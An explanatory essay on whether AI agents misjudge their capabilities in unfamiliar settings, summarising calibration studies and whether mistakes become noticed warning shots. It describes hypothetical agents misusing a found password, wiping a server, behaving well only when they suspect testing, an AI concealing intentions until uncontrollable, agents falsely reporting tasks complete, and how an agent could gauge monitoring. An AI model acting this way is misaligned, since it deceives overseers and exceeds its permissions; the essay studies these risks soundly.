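# Do AI systems misjudge what they can do in new environments, and would their early mistakes be noticed?

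## What can an AI system be wrong about when it acts somewhere new?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by acting on a computer or some other part of the world. Most current agents consist of a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, and tools that turn the model's output into commands, file edits and messages. Developers train and test agents in a limited range of settings, and customers then use them in others. A *novel environment* is a setting that differs from the system's training and test settings in ways that affect whether its actions succeed. For example, an unfamiliar backup program that locks files at midnight would make a setting novel, but a different desktop wallpaper wouldn't.

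To act sensibly in a new environment, an agent needs a *self-assessment*, an estimate of whether it can do something and what that would take. The estimate can be a probability the system states when asked, or one an observer infers from which tasks it takes on or leaves. It need not resemble a human feeling of confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that the probabilities language models state strongly predict the models' later decisions, which is some reason to treat a stated probability as the estimate the model acts on.

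An AI system's good record in other environments doesn't guarantee that it will do well in a new one. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, illustrates this with two barrels. Random draws from one barrel support a statistical guarantee about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from the other. The article is about whether good behaviour carries over from a weak system to a strong one, but the same logic applies to success rates. Environments can be similar, so an agent that has worked on fifty office networks has some evidence about the fifty-first. How much evidence it has depends on how the new network differs, which the agent may not know.

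### One agent, four ways to be wrong

Suppose a company gives an agent a login to its network and asks it to move the customer records from an old server to a new one by Friday. The agent has done similar moves in training, but never on this network.

An AI system may misjudge its own ability. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old server, and its conversion script corrupts the server's date format. If the agent overrates the script, it runs it, and the next morning the sales staff complain about wrong birth dates. If the script would have worked but the agent underrates it, the agent reports that it can't do the job, a technician moves the records by hand, and nobody learns that the agent could have done it.

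An AI system may also misjudge the time, resources and knowledge a task requires. An agent that underestimates what it needs to know before moving files off an old server could write flawless scripts and still stop payroll, because the payroll system reads that server every Thursday night and only three people in the building know this. An agent that overestimates the requirements will usually postpone or decline the job, though the overestimate is sometimes visible, as when an agent asks for administrator rights over the whole network to move one folder.

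An AI agent can also misjudge what other people on the network will detect or tolerate. Suppose it finds a colleague's password in an old configuration file, and the password opens a locked folder that it needs. The agent may be right about whether the system logs the access but wrong about whether the administrator would see it as initiative or a break-in, or the reverse. If it expects too little scrutiny, it uses the password and sets off an alarm. If it expects too much, it leaves the folder alone, and the company can't tell that it would have used the password on a network it believed was unmonitored.

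Finally, the agent may be wrong about what kind of setting it is in. Developers often test agents on replicas of real networks. An agent that mistakes the real network for a replica might wipe the old server to save a step, destroying the records. The opposite mistake mostly just makes an agent work more carefully than it needs to. But if a *misaligned system*, one that pursues something its developers and users did not intend, mistakes a replica for the real network and tries to take something it shouldn't, its developers see this happen where it does no harm. If it suspects that every setting is a test, it may behave well everywhere, and its developers would not see that it is misaligned.

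Overconfident errors tend to leave evidence, such as corrupted records or an alarm, while overcautious errors mostly leave none. Judging AI systems by their failures therefore relies on a biased sample, since even systems that usually underrate themselves could produce a log of a thousand failed actions. To find the overcautious errors, someone has to collect a system's estimate of its chances and then have it do the task regardless. Barkan and colleagues did this with 1,140 Python programming tasks, separately prompting each model to do the task and to give its *in-advance confidence*, the probability of success that it states before an attempt. All the models they tested were overconfident, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial underconfidence on easy tests.

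### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between an agent's stated probabilities of success and how often it actually succeeds. A well-calibrated agent completes about 70 per cent of the tasks to which it gives a probability of 0.7. *Overconfidence* is a form of miscalibration in which predicted success is higher, on average, than actual success. *Discrimination* is the agent's ability to tell tasks it can do from tasks it cannot, whatever its average confidence.

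An agent can be very badly calibrated and still rank tasks well. Suppose an agent can do four out of ten tasks, and it states a 0.95 probability of success for each of those four and 0.85 for each of the other six. Its average prediction is 0.89 and its success rate is 0.40, so its overconfidence is 0.49. But its ranking is perfect, because it gave every task it can do a higher probability than every task it can't.

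The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the agent gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it can do than to a randomly chosen task it cannot do, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The agent above can do four of its tasks and cannot do the other six, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. All of them are in the right order, so its AUROC is 1. If it had given 0.99 to one of the six tasks it cannot do, four pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would fall to 20/24, or about 0.83.

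A second agent, which gives 0.4 to all ten tasks, is perfectly calibrated on this set. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its estimates don't help in choosing which tasks to attempt.

The difference matters because bad calibration alone is fairly easy to correct. Anyone who has the first agent's track record can learn to treat its 0.85 as a prediction of failure, and perhaps the agent can too, but rescaling the second agent's estimates doesn't help. An overconfident system with good discrimination could therefore fail many times in a short period and then rather suddenly stop failing.

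People who rely on an agent also make estimates, which can go wrong in the same two ways. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) distinguishes a "calibration gap" from a "discrimination gap" between a model's confidence and people's confidence in its answers. A supervisor who trusts an agent's report that the records have moved safely may judge the outcome less accurately than the agent does.

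### When an attempt is worth the risk

How much an error matters depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability of success, *b* the gain from success and *c* the loss from failure, both measured against doing nothing. The expected value of an attempt is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

and this is positive when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the *attempt threshold*, the estimated probability of success above which acting is worth the risk of failure. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), a forum post that preceded their paper, uses this rule to model an agent that chooses among work contracts. The model leaves out risk aversion, which would raise the threshold. The rule describes which attempts are worth the risk, but a real system may not follow it.

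When success gains as much as failure loses, *b* = *c* = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The overconfident agent gives each of its ten tasks a probability above 0.5, so it attempts them all, succeeds at four, fails at six and ends up 2 behind. If it raised its cut-off to 0.9, it would attempt only the four it can do and end up 4 ahead. Barkan and colleagues ran a comparable calculation on the stated probabilities of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for contracts of which it could complete half. Taking those probabilities at face value meant accepting every contract, for an expected profit of zero. With the best cut-off, 0.97, the model would earn about 0.1 per contract, against 0.5 for an agent that knew exactly what it could do. Correcting its overconfidence helped, but it still missed most of the available profit because its discrimination was weak.

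If *b* = 9 and *c* = 1, the threshold drops to 0.1, because one success makes up for nine failures. A perfectly calibrated agent with a 15 per cent chance of success should then act, even though it will fail 17 times out of 20. A failed action is only weak evidence of misjudgement unless one also knows the stakes, so an observer might wrongly conclude that this agent badly overrates itself. If the stakes are reversed, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the same agent does not act and there is no outcome to observe.

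The four misjudgements affect different parts of this formula. Errors about ability or about the task's requirements distort *p*. Errors about other people can distort both *p* and *c*, because a failed attempt may lead to a shutdown if someone detects it. In an example from Barkan and colleagues, an agent is instructed to carry out a cyberattack. A failed action can expose the operation, so an agent that can predict its failures has more potential for misuse. An agent that mistakes a real network for a replica may estimate *p* correctly and still act when it shouldn't, because it treats the loss from failure as zero.

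### Near misses and warning shots

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of chance, a safeguard or the system's own error. If the agent starts to wipe the old server and the command fails because of a typing error, that is a near miss. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to advanced AI, has a similar definition: an undesired, unacceptable and unplanned event that results in no loss but could have done so under different conditions or in a different environment. "Unplanned" needs some care with AI agents, since the system may have planned the action in detail. The people responsible for it did not. (The term also has an unrelated use, found on the website Reducing Suffering, for an AI whose values are almost right and which may do enormous harm for that reason.)

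Definitions of an AI incident disagree about whether events that harm no one count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events, while the definitions of the OECD and the EU AI Act are based on harm that has happened. California's SB 53 falls between these because it covers one kind of event that need not have hurt anybody: a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), older safety-critical fields count near misses and other precursors as incidents, and the US National Transportation Safety Board requires reports of some malfunctions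 that harm no one.

A *warning shot* is a near miss or a limited harm that people notice and take as evidence of a larger danger. The mistyped command, though a near miss, becomes a warning shot only if someone reads the log and is alarmed for the right reason. Showing that AI systems will make mistakes is therefore not enough to show that there will be warning shots.

### What has to happen for a mistake to help

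A misjudgement is useful only if it happens, it causes no serious harm, and people notice it, understand it and correct its cause. Each of these five conditions can fail on its own. If, for illustration, each had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the previous ones had held, all five would hold about a third of the time.

People can learn from a misjudgement only if it leads the system to act. If an agent leaves a locked folder alone because it wrongly expects to be caught, nobody learns anything from the error. A misaligned system that is still too weak to succeed will act only if it overestimates its chances or the stakes make even a small chance worth taking.

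The action also has to *fall short of serious harm*. A failed action can still be harmful, as when the conversion script failed at its task and ruined the records. This condition also makes the next one harder to meet, because people are less likely to look into milder events.

Detecting an AI system's mistakes depends partly on people noticing them. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3 per cent of incidents were detected through human reports rather than automated monitors. That figure excludes incidents that were never detected.

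Once investigators notice a problem, they have to work out why it happened. If the agent uses a colleague's password, it may have read "move the records by Friday" as permission, or it may be disposed to get around any obstacle to finishing a task. Both cases set off the same alarm, so to tell them apart, investigators need a record of the agent's actions, its instructions, any changes to its permissions, and the company's decisions about oversight.

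Finally, *correction* means a change that removes the cause of a bad action, rather than one that only stops the action that was seen. In a deliberately crude fable from Arbital, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. It discovers that tickling people works, and the programmers block that method. Later, when it has more options, it works out that heroin would also produce smiles. By then it can also predict that the programmers would object and alter it, so it holds back and behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it. Similarly, on the office network, the company could change the colleague's password. The agent would never use that password again, but whatever led it to do so would remain.

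How much correction a warning must produce depends on the danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets a higher bar because it is about whether an event would lead society to restrain AI development. Its criteria include early timing and attribution to AI, which fit the conditions above, but also suddenness, surprise and a public backlash. A developer who finds a fault in a log can remove its cause without a backlash, but one might be needed to fix a fault that every developer shares and none can afford to fix alone.

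## How well do current AI systems predict their own success?

Programming tasks suit research on self-assessment because automatic tests can check whether a program works. Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments with these tasks. The first two tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and the third tested only OpenAI and Claude models.

### Estimates made before a task

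The first experiment used 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt told it not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing a task it had claimed it could do would be "a very costly mistake". Most of the models were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do, but only slightly.

Only the Claude family got better at predicting its own success as models became newer and more capable. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend, although Barkan and colleagues had expected newer and more capable models to do better. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before. Claude's discrimination also seemed to improve, but most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. When Barkan and colleagues modelled contract work in their forum post, the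 least capable model they tested, Llama 3 70B, had the highest expected profit because it overrated itself less than the others.

Average overconfidence is an awkward measure of self-knowledge, because it also depends on how good the model is at the tasks. For example, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. The models were GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download and run, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are each about an eightieth of its size. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

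GLM-5.2, the large model, came closest to predicting its own success rate mainly because it solved more of the tasks, so its smaller overestimate doesn't show that it knows its limits much better. Adding each model's overestimate to its success rate gives fairly similar average predictions of about 86, 77 and 80 per cent, while the actual success rates were 73, 55 and 42 per cent. On one task from the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

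Some of the fall in overconfidence across the Claude models could have the same cause. That wouldn't explain their rising AUROC, because a model that solves more tasks doesn't automatically get better at ranking them by how likely it is to succeed.

### Learning from failure

The second experiment tested whether models correct their estimates after failing. A model received nine programming contracts in sequence and could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract paid one dollar if the program worked and cost one dollar if it didn't. The model could look back at the earlier contracts, its decisions and the results, which all stayed in the conversation.

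Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each trial had nine contracts, and they ran one trial for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-4.1, so a model that accepted every contract would again earn nothing on average, and a model that knew exactly which ones it could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

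GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing over the nine contracts. Its average predicted chance of success hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, but its AUROC didn't improve and its stated chances of success fell only somewhat.

A model can earn more just by becoming more selective. The overconfident agent with ten tasks, for example, made a net gain once it raised its cut-off. Sonnet 3.5 could already rank the contracts to some extent, and it began to profit from this once it declined the ones it ranked near the bottom.

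The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, mostly for this reason. More capable models tended to learn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After nine contracts, every model's estimates of its chance of success still averaged above 50 per cent, even though it could not complete half of the contracts and its prompt included an instruction to treat any failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

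The design probably makes the models look a little better at predicting their own success than they are. A task that every model solves should be easier to tell from one that every model fails than two tasks of middling difficulty are to tell apart. The even mix also helps. In their forum post, Barkan and colleagues found that the models' ability to rank tasks helped only when they could complete a middling share of the contracts. When they could complete nearly all or nearly none, a model could do as well by accepting every contract or declining every contract.

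### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

A model that loses money on contracts might misjudge its chances of success, or it might judge them well but not act on them. To tell which, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model's decisions were rational given its own stated probabilities. They grouped the decisions by how much profit the model had made so far, then found the cut-off in stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. Nearly all decisions fell on the right side of it.

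They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off, an agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If *w* is its profit so far, *u*(*w*) the value it places on that profit and *p* the cut-off, this means

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one by one. For example, suppose a model that has made no profit so far accepts a contract only if it thinks its chance of success is at least 80 per cent. Then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) = −4, and the model treats losing a dollar as four times as bad as gaining one is good.

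Every model preferred more money to less and was averse to risk. This risk aversion partly offset the models' overconfidence. It also meant that they required high confidence to accept a contract, so a small drop in stated confidence could put many estimates below the cut-off and lead a model to decline many more contracts. The models' choices made sense given their estimates, but they lost money because the estimates were too high.

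If agents act sensibly on inflated estimates of their own success, they will attempt things they can't do, and some of those attempts will be visible and could serve as warnings. But better estimates alone would then make failed attempts much rarer, because the agents wouldn't also have to learn to use them.

### Estimates during and after the work

An agent gets more information as it works, so its estimates should improve. The third experiment tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported bug in existing software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The eventual outcome is a better target for these estimates than the latest step because, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues, a long task has many valid routes and it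 is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

The models' estimates of their own success mostly did not improve as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated successes from failures, rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence at first grew faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, but confidence on the failed tasks later caught up. Most OpenAI models got modestly better at telling success from failure as they worked.

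*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question with newer models and harder repairs. It used 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and other copies estimated its chance of success at different points. The estimating copies could read the software's code but couldn't run it. The table gives the average estimates in per cent, some calculated from the paper's overconfidence figures.

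| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Three-quarters through | After the work | After, with a prompt to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, succeeded on 22 per cent of the tasks. Before the work, it put its chance of success at 99 per cent on average. Copies of it that reviewed the finished repairs put the chance at 77 per cent. Reviewing the repairs made the estimates less extreme but didn't help the model tell good repairs from bad ones. Its AUROC, a measure of how well the estimates separated successes from failures, was 0.53 before the work and 0.51 after, both close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

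The other two models also did slightly worse at this after seeing the repair than before the work began. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.64 to 0.55 and GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.62 to 0.58. With only 100 tasks the uncertainty is large (the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before the work is 0.50 to 0.75), so none of these drops is reliable by itself. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from what made the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success because the repair depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy repair, it raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the repair failed.

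Confidence fell during the work, most of all for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated success rate ended up below its real one. But confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a supervisor couldn't have used the drop to decide which jobs to stop. The Claude Sonnet models in the third experiment showed the reverse pattern, but both the models and the set-ups were different. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a separate copy of the model read the record of the work and was prompted to consider signs of confusion, while the Sonnet models assessed their own work as they did it. Stated confidence seems to depend a good deal on who gives the estimate and how the question is framed.

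### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Overconfidence also fell, by 13 to 15 points for all three models, when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to find problems before giving a probability (last column of the table). In one task, a one-line change meant to make a book catalogue display a new identifier failed. In an ordinary review, the copy had given the change an 85 per cent chance of success. When told to look for problems, the copy found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave 25 per cent.

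A prompt like this could help by making the model find real faults, or simply by lowering every estimate, which improves the average when most repairs fail. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it seems to have only lowered the estimates, which fell by 11 points on repairs that worked and 12 on repairs that failed. A simple statistical rescaling of the model's ordinary estimates gave better calibration than the new prompt. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points on repairs that worked and 18 on those that failed, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. Those two models may have found more faults, but the sample is too small to be sure.

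The models also tended to be wrong about the same tasks. In 87 per cent of cases, all three made the same prediction before the work about whether the repair would succeed, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. These are *correlated errors*, mistakes that many systems share because of common weights, training or data. A company that asked a rival developer's model for a second opinion would usually have got the same wrong answer. Under the bug-hunting prompt, the models agreed in only 44 per cent of cases, and 38 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

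### Can a model anticipate its own answers?

Short-answer questions are a simpler test of whether a model can predict its own success than long programming tasks, where an agent may fail for reasons nobody could see at the start. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models questions on factual recall, mathematics and logical reasoning, and had them estimate their chance of being correct both before and after answering.

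The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, estimated their chances of success before answering with an average AUROC of 0.61 on both facts and mathematics, and 0.73 on logic. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to 0.61 on software repairs, so task length alone can't explain the weak predictions. Estimates made after answering were usually somewhat better, with the largest gain in mathematics. Working through a problem may reveal difficulties that the question doesn't show, whereas a reviewer of a finished repair mostly sees whether it looks right.

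Kale also looked for information that the models' stated confidence leaves out. In five smaller open models, he could read the internal activations, the values the network computes as it processes a question. He used them to fit linear probes, simple formulas that predict whether the answer will be correct. Applied before the model answered, the best probes beat the model's stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC.

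So the activations carry more information about coming success than the model's stated estimates do. But the probe's better calibration is unsurprising, because it learned from hundreds of questions with known results, which the model didn't have when it gave its estimates. The probe may also be detecting how hard a question is in general, rather than the model's assessment of its own abilities. Still, the result suggests that self-assessment could improve without new knowledge if developers found a way to extract the information already in the activations.

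### Newer models and forecasts of time

None of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested a related skill, predicting how long a task will take, in those two models and in GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. Each agent estimated how long it would take to complete each of 222 tasks, and was then timed on the same tasks in separate runs.

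The three agents mostly overestimated how long tasks would take. Each had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median task took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. A typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the real times, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones.

These agents overestimate what a task requires. If they also overestimate their chances of success, as older models do, then overconfidence alone can't explain both errors. An agent might accept a task it can't do but turn down one it could have finished before a deadline.

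Earlier, smaller tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko show how easily a model can look well calibrated by accident. They asked two models from earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Both gave roughly the same forecast for most programs, around an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked good. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too long. When the newer Opus 5 and Sol could also read a program's documentation, or use tools in a test environment, before forecasting, their forecasts didn't become consistently more accurate, and Sol's got longer.

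### Does a model act on the confidence it states?

Models gave all the estimates of success above because someone asked for them. The contract experiment is the main reason to think that models act on such estimates, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same line. A language model bases each piece of text on the text before it, so a decision written after "40%" will tend to fit that number, whatever would have driven the decision if nobody had asked for a number. Asking for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another would be a stronger test.

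The analysis has other weaknesses. A cut-off trivially fits a model that accepts nearly every contract, since any low cut-off predicts its choices. The prompt also instructed the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about, which may explain some of their apparent risk aversion.

Everyday use suggests that agents often fail to report problems they could identify if asked. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, hard tasks. The agents often said they had finished when they had left parts of a task undone. But when he asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. One agent ran a script to set up some new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that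 it had failed. When the computers didn't work and the researcher asked about it, the agent could say that the script had failed.

An agent's unprompted report is therefore a poor guide to its self-assessment. The agent may not have been hiding a better estimate, since the question may have prompted it to check its record for the first time. The essay leaves open how much of this knowledge was available to the agent when it wrote its report. Asking directly doesn't always produce an accurate estimate either. Kaddour and colleagues did so and still got estimates of 61 to 77 per cent for repairs that mostly failed. A subtle fault in a repair is harder to see in the record of the work than a skipped step.

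According to Redwood Research, the parts that the agents skipped were typically the harder ones, or the ones the model was more likely to get wrong. If so, the agents' behaviour showed some ability to tell what they could do from what they couldn't, even while they claimed complete success. The researcher guesses that training rewarded models for leaving out the parts where they might visibly fail. This is one user's experience, on tasks chosen to stretch the models, and he didn't count how often each behaviour occurred. But it is a reason to doubt that a model whose stated confidence is too high will always act on it. A misaligned system could claim high confidence when asked and still avoid the actions most likely to expose it.

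### Familiar ground

In the first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, the working that some models do before they reply. Otherwise a model could have solved the task before estimating whether it would succeed. The models might have learned more from their failed contracts with reasoning on, but it is unlikely to remove their overconfidence altogether. In the third experiment, which included some reasoning models, those models were no better than the others at predicting their success.

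In these studies, success means passing the benchmark's tests. If a test wrongly rejects a correct program, a model that was right to be confident looks overconfident. Such errors would somewhat inflate the measured overconfidence, but they could hardly explain a 55-point gap.

The larger limitation is that programming benchmarks aren't novel environments, since fixing reported faults in software is close to what developers train these models to do. Suvarna and colleagues provide a little evidence about what happens when the tasks change. Tmax-9B's success rate was 24 points lower on the harder of their two benchmarks than on the easier one, and its average prediction was about 22 points lower. The other two models adjusted their predictions almost as well. The models remained overconfident on the harder benchmark, but by only two or three points more than on the easier one.

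That result is better than one might have feared, but the models made their predictions from the task descriptions alone, so the descriptions must have revealed much of the extra difficulty. An agent on an unfamiliar office network may not get such informative instructions. If the payroll system reads the old server every Thursday night and the instructions don't mention it, moving the files looks just as easy as it would on a network where moving them is safe.

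## Why would a capable system misjudge a new environment?

Before an agent moves any files, it has to judge its chances of success from signs it can see, such as clear instructions or a script that passes a test run. It has learned from training and past work how those signs relate to success or failure. In a new environment, the same signs can appear but no longer predict the result.

### Confidence learned on familiar data

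Suppose an agent has moved files on fifty office networks. When its script passed a test run, the move succeeded 80 per cent of the time, so the agent learned to state a probability of 0.8 after a passed test. On the fifty-first network, a backup program locks files at midnight and ruins half of the moves that would otherwise have worked. The script still passes its test and the agent still states 0.8, but only 40 per cent of the moves succeed. If the lock mostly ruins long, simple copying jobs, which succeeded most reliably elsewhere, the agent also gets worse at ranking jobs by their chance of success.

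*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Such differences are common in real-world use, and users then need good uncertainty estimates to know which outputs to trust. Early work on distribution shift dealt with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared methods of estimating a classifier's uncertainty on shifted data. They believed theirs was the first rigorous large-scale comparison. More recently, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, listed distribution shift among the causes of false statements by language models.

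A shift does less damage to the agent's estimates when the agent can see it. Suvarna and colleagues' models adjusted their predictions fairly well to harder tasks, presumably because the task descriptions revealed the difficulty. The midnight lock isn't in any description, so the agent has no such cue to adjust its estimate. An observer who discounts the agent's estimates based on its record has the same problem, because that record also comes from the fifty old networks.

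### Tests that reward guessing

Some overconfidence exists before the environment changes. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because most tests don't reward admitting ignorance. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded answers this way. One of the nine was SWE-bench, the original version of the software-repair tests used in the experiments on confidence.

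The loss *c* is zero on such a test, so the attempt threshold, *c*/(*b* + *c*), is also zero. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *b* = 1 and *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), the threshold equals *t*. A target of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9 points, and a target of 0.75 needs 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula).

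This explains why a model attempts too much, but it is a weaker explanation for why the model's stated probabilities are too high. A model could correctly estimate its chance of success at 10 per cent and still guess. The high probabilities may come from another part of training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model learns to sound confident even when it is uncertain.

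Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI comparison that fits this account. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues expect the earlier model to be calibrated because the first stage of training teaches a model to give high probability to the text it sees. If the model consistently gave too much probability to the statements it considers likely, scaling all of those probabilities down would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the discrepancy.

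That evidence comes from an old model answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from judging whether it can complete an hour of work on somebody's network. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews several explanations of false answers, also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The incentive to guess may still matter a good deal for agents. Barkan and colleagues charged their models for failed contracts and warned them about overconfidence, but the estimates stayed too high, so a penalty in the instructions apparently doesn't undo what a model learned when failure wasn't penalized.

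### Old descriptions and uneven abilities

A language model learns about AI largely from text that predates it and describes earlier models. If it judges itself by those descriptions, it will underrate itself wherever abilities have improved since. Its developers can add a description of the new model later, but they don't know everything it can do either.

The overlong time forecasts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected fit this pattern, since they could come from text about slower workers, human or artificial, though they could also have other causes. Outdated descriptions don't explain well why the models overestimated their chances of success, since such descriptions should lower those estimates.

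An AI system's abilities are also uneven. *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against expecting an AI catastrophe, points out that developers weed out the flaws that hurt a system's performance in its main domain and leave flaws elsewhere. The world chess champion Bobby Fischer, for example, believed wild conspiracy theories, which did his chess no harm. The essay therefore predicts that a general AI would be especially flawed at things nobody built it for, such as conquering the planet. A commenter objected that developers may well train a system in many of the skills needed for that, including strategic planning, influencing people and controlling physical systems.

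An agent with uneven abilities misjudges itself when it infers one ability from another. A person who can write a sorting program can surely count the letters in a word. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though there is only one. Such models receive text in chunks like "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. The gap was easy to close, but it could not be inferred from the model's other skills. A model that has learned from human writing which skills go together will tend to overlook such gaps in its own abilities.

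### Actions that nobody can rehearse

Practice would expose many of these errors. The agent can test its conversion script on ten copied records before converting the rest, but it can't practice wiping the only server. If it arrives on Friday and finishes on Wednesday, it also never sees the payroll system read the old server on Thursday night.

Estimating the risk of a rare outcome takes many trials. Suppose an agent uses a colleague's password thirty times and nobody reacts. If each use had a 10 per cent chance of detection, the chance of thirty undetected uses would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The agent can therefore be fairly sure that the risk is below 10 per cent, but not that it is below 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, *n* uneventful trials rule out only risks above about 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 of them to show that a risk is below one in a thousand. If detection leads to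 shutdown, any agent that is still running will have a clean record, whatever the risk is.

An agent's trials can also mislead it. An administrator might log every visit to a locked folder but react only when somebody copies all of it. An agent that opens one file at a time would wrongly conclude that nobody is watching. Overseers can arrange this by hiding their monitoring or planting a decoy folder. They can also claim to see more than they do, and the agent will then leave alone things it could have taken unnoticed.

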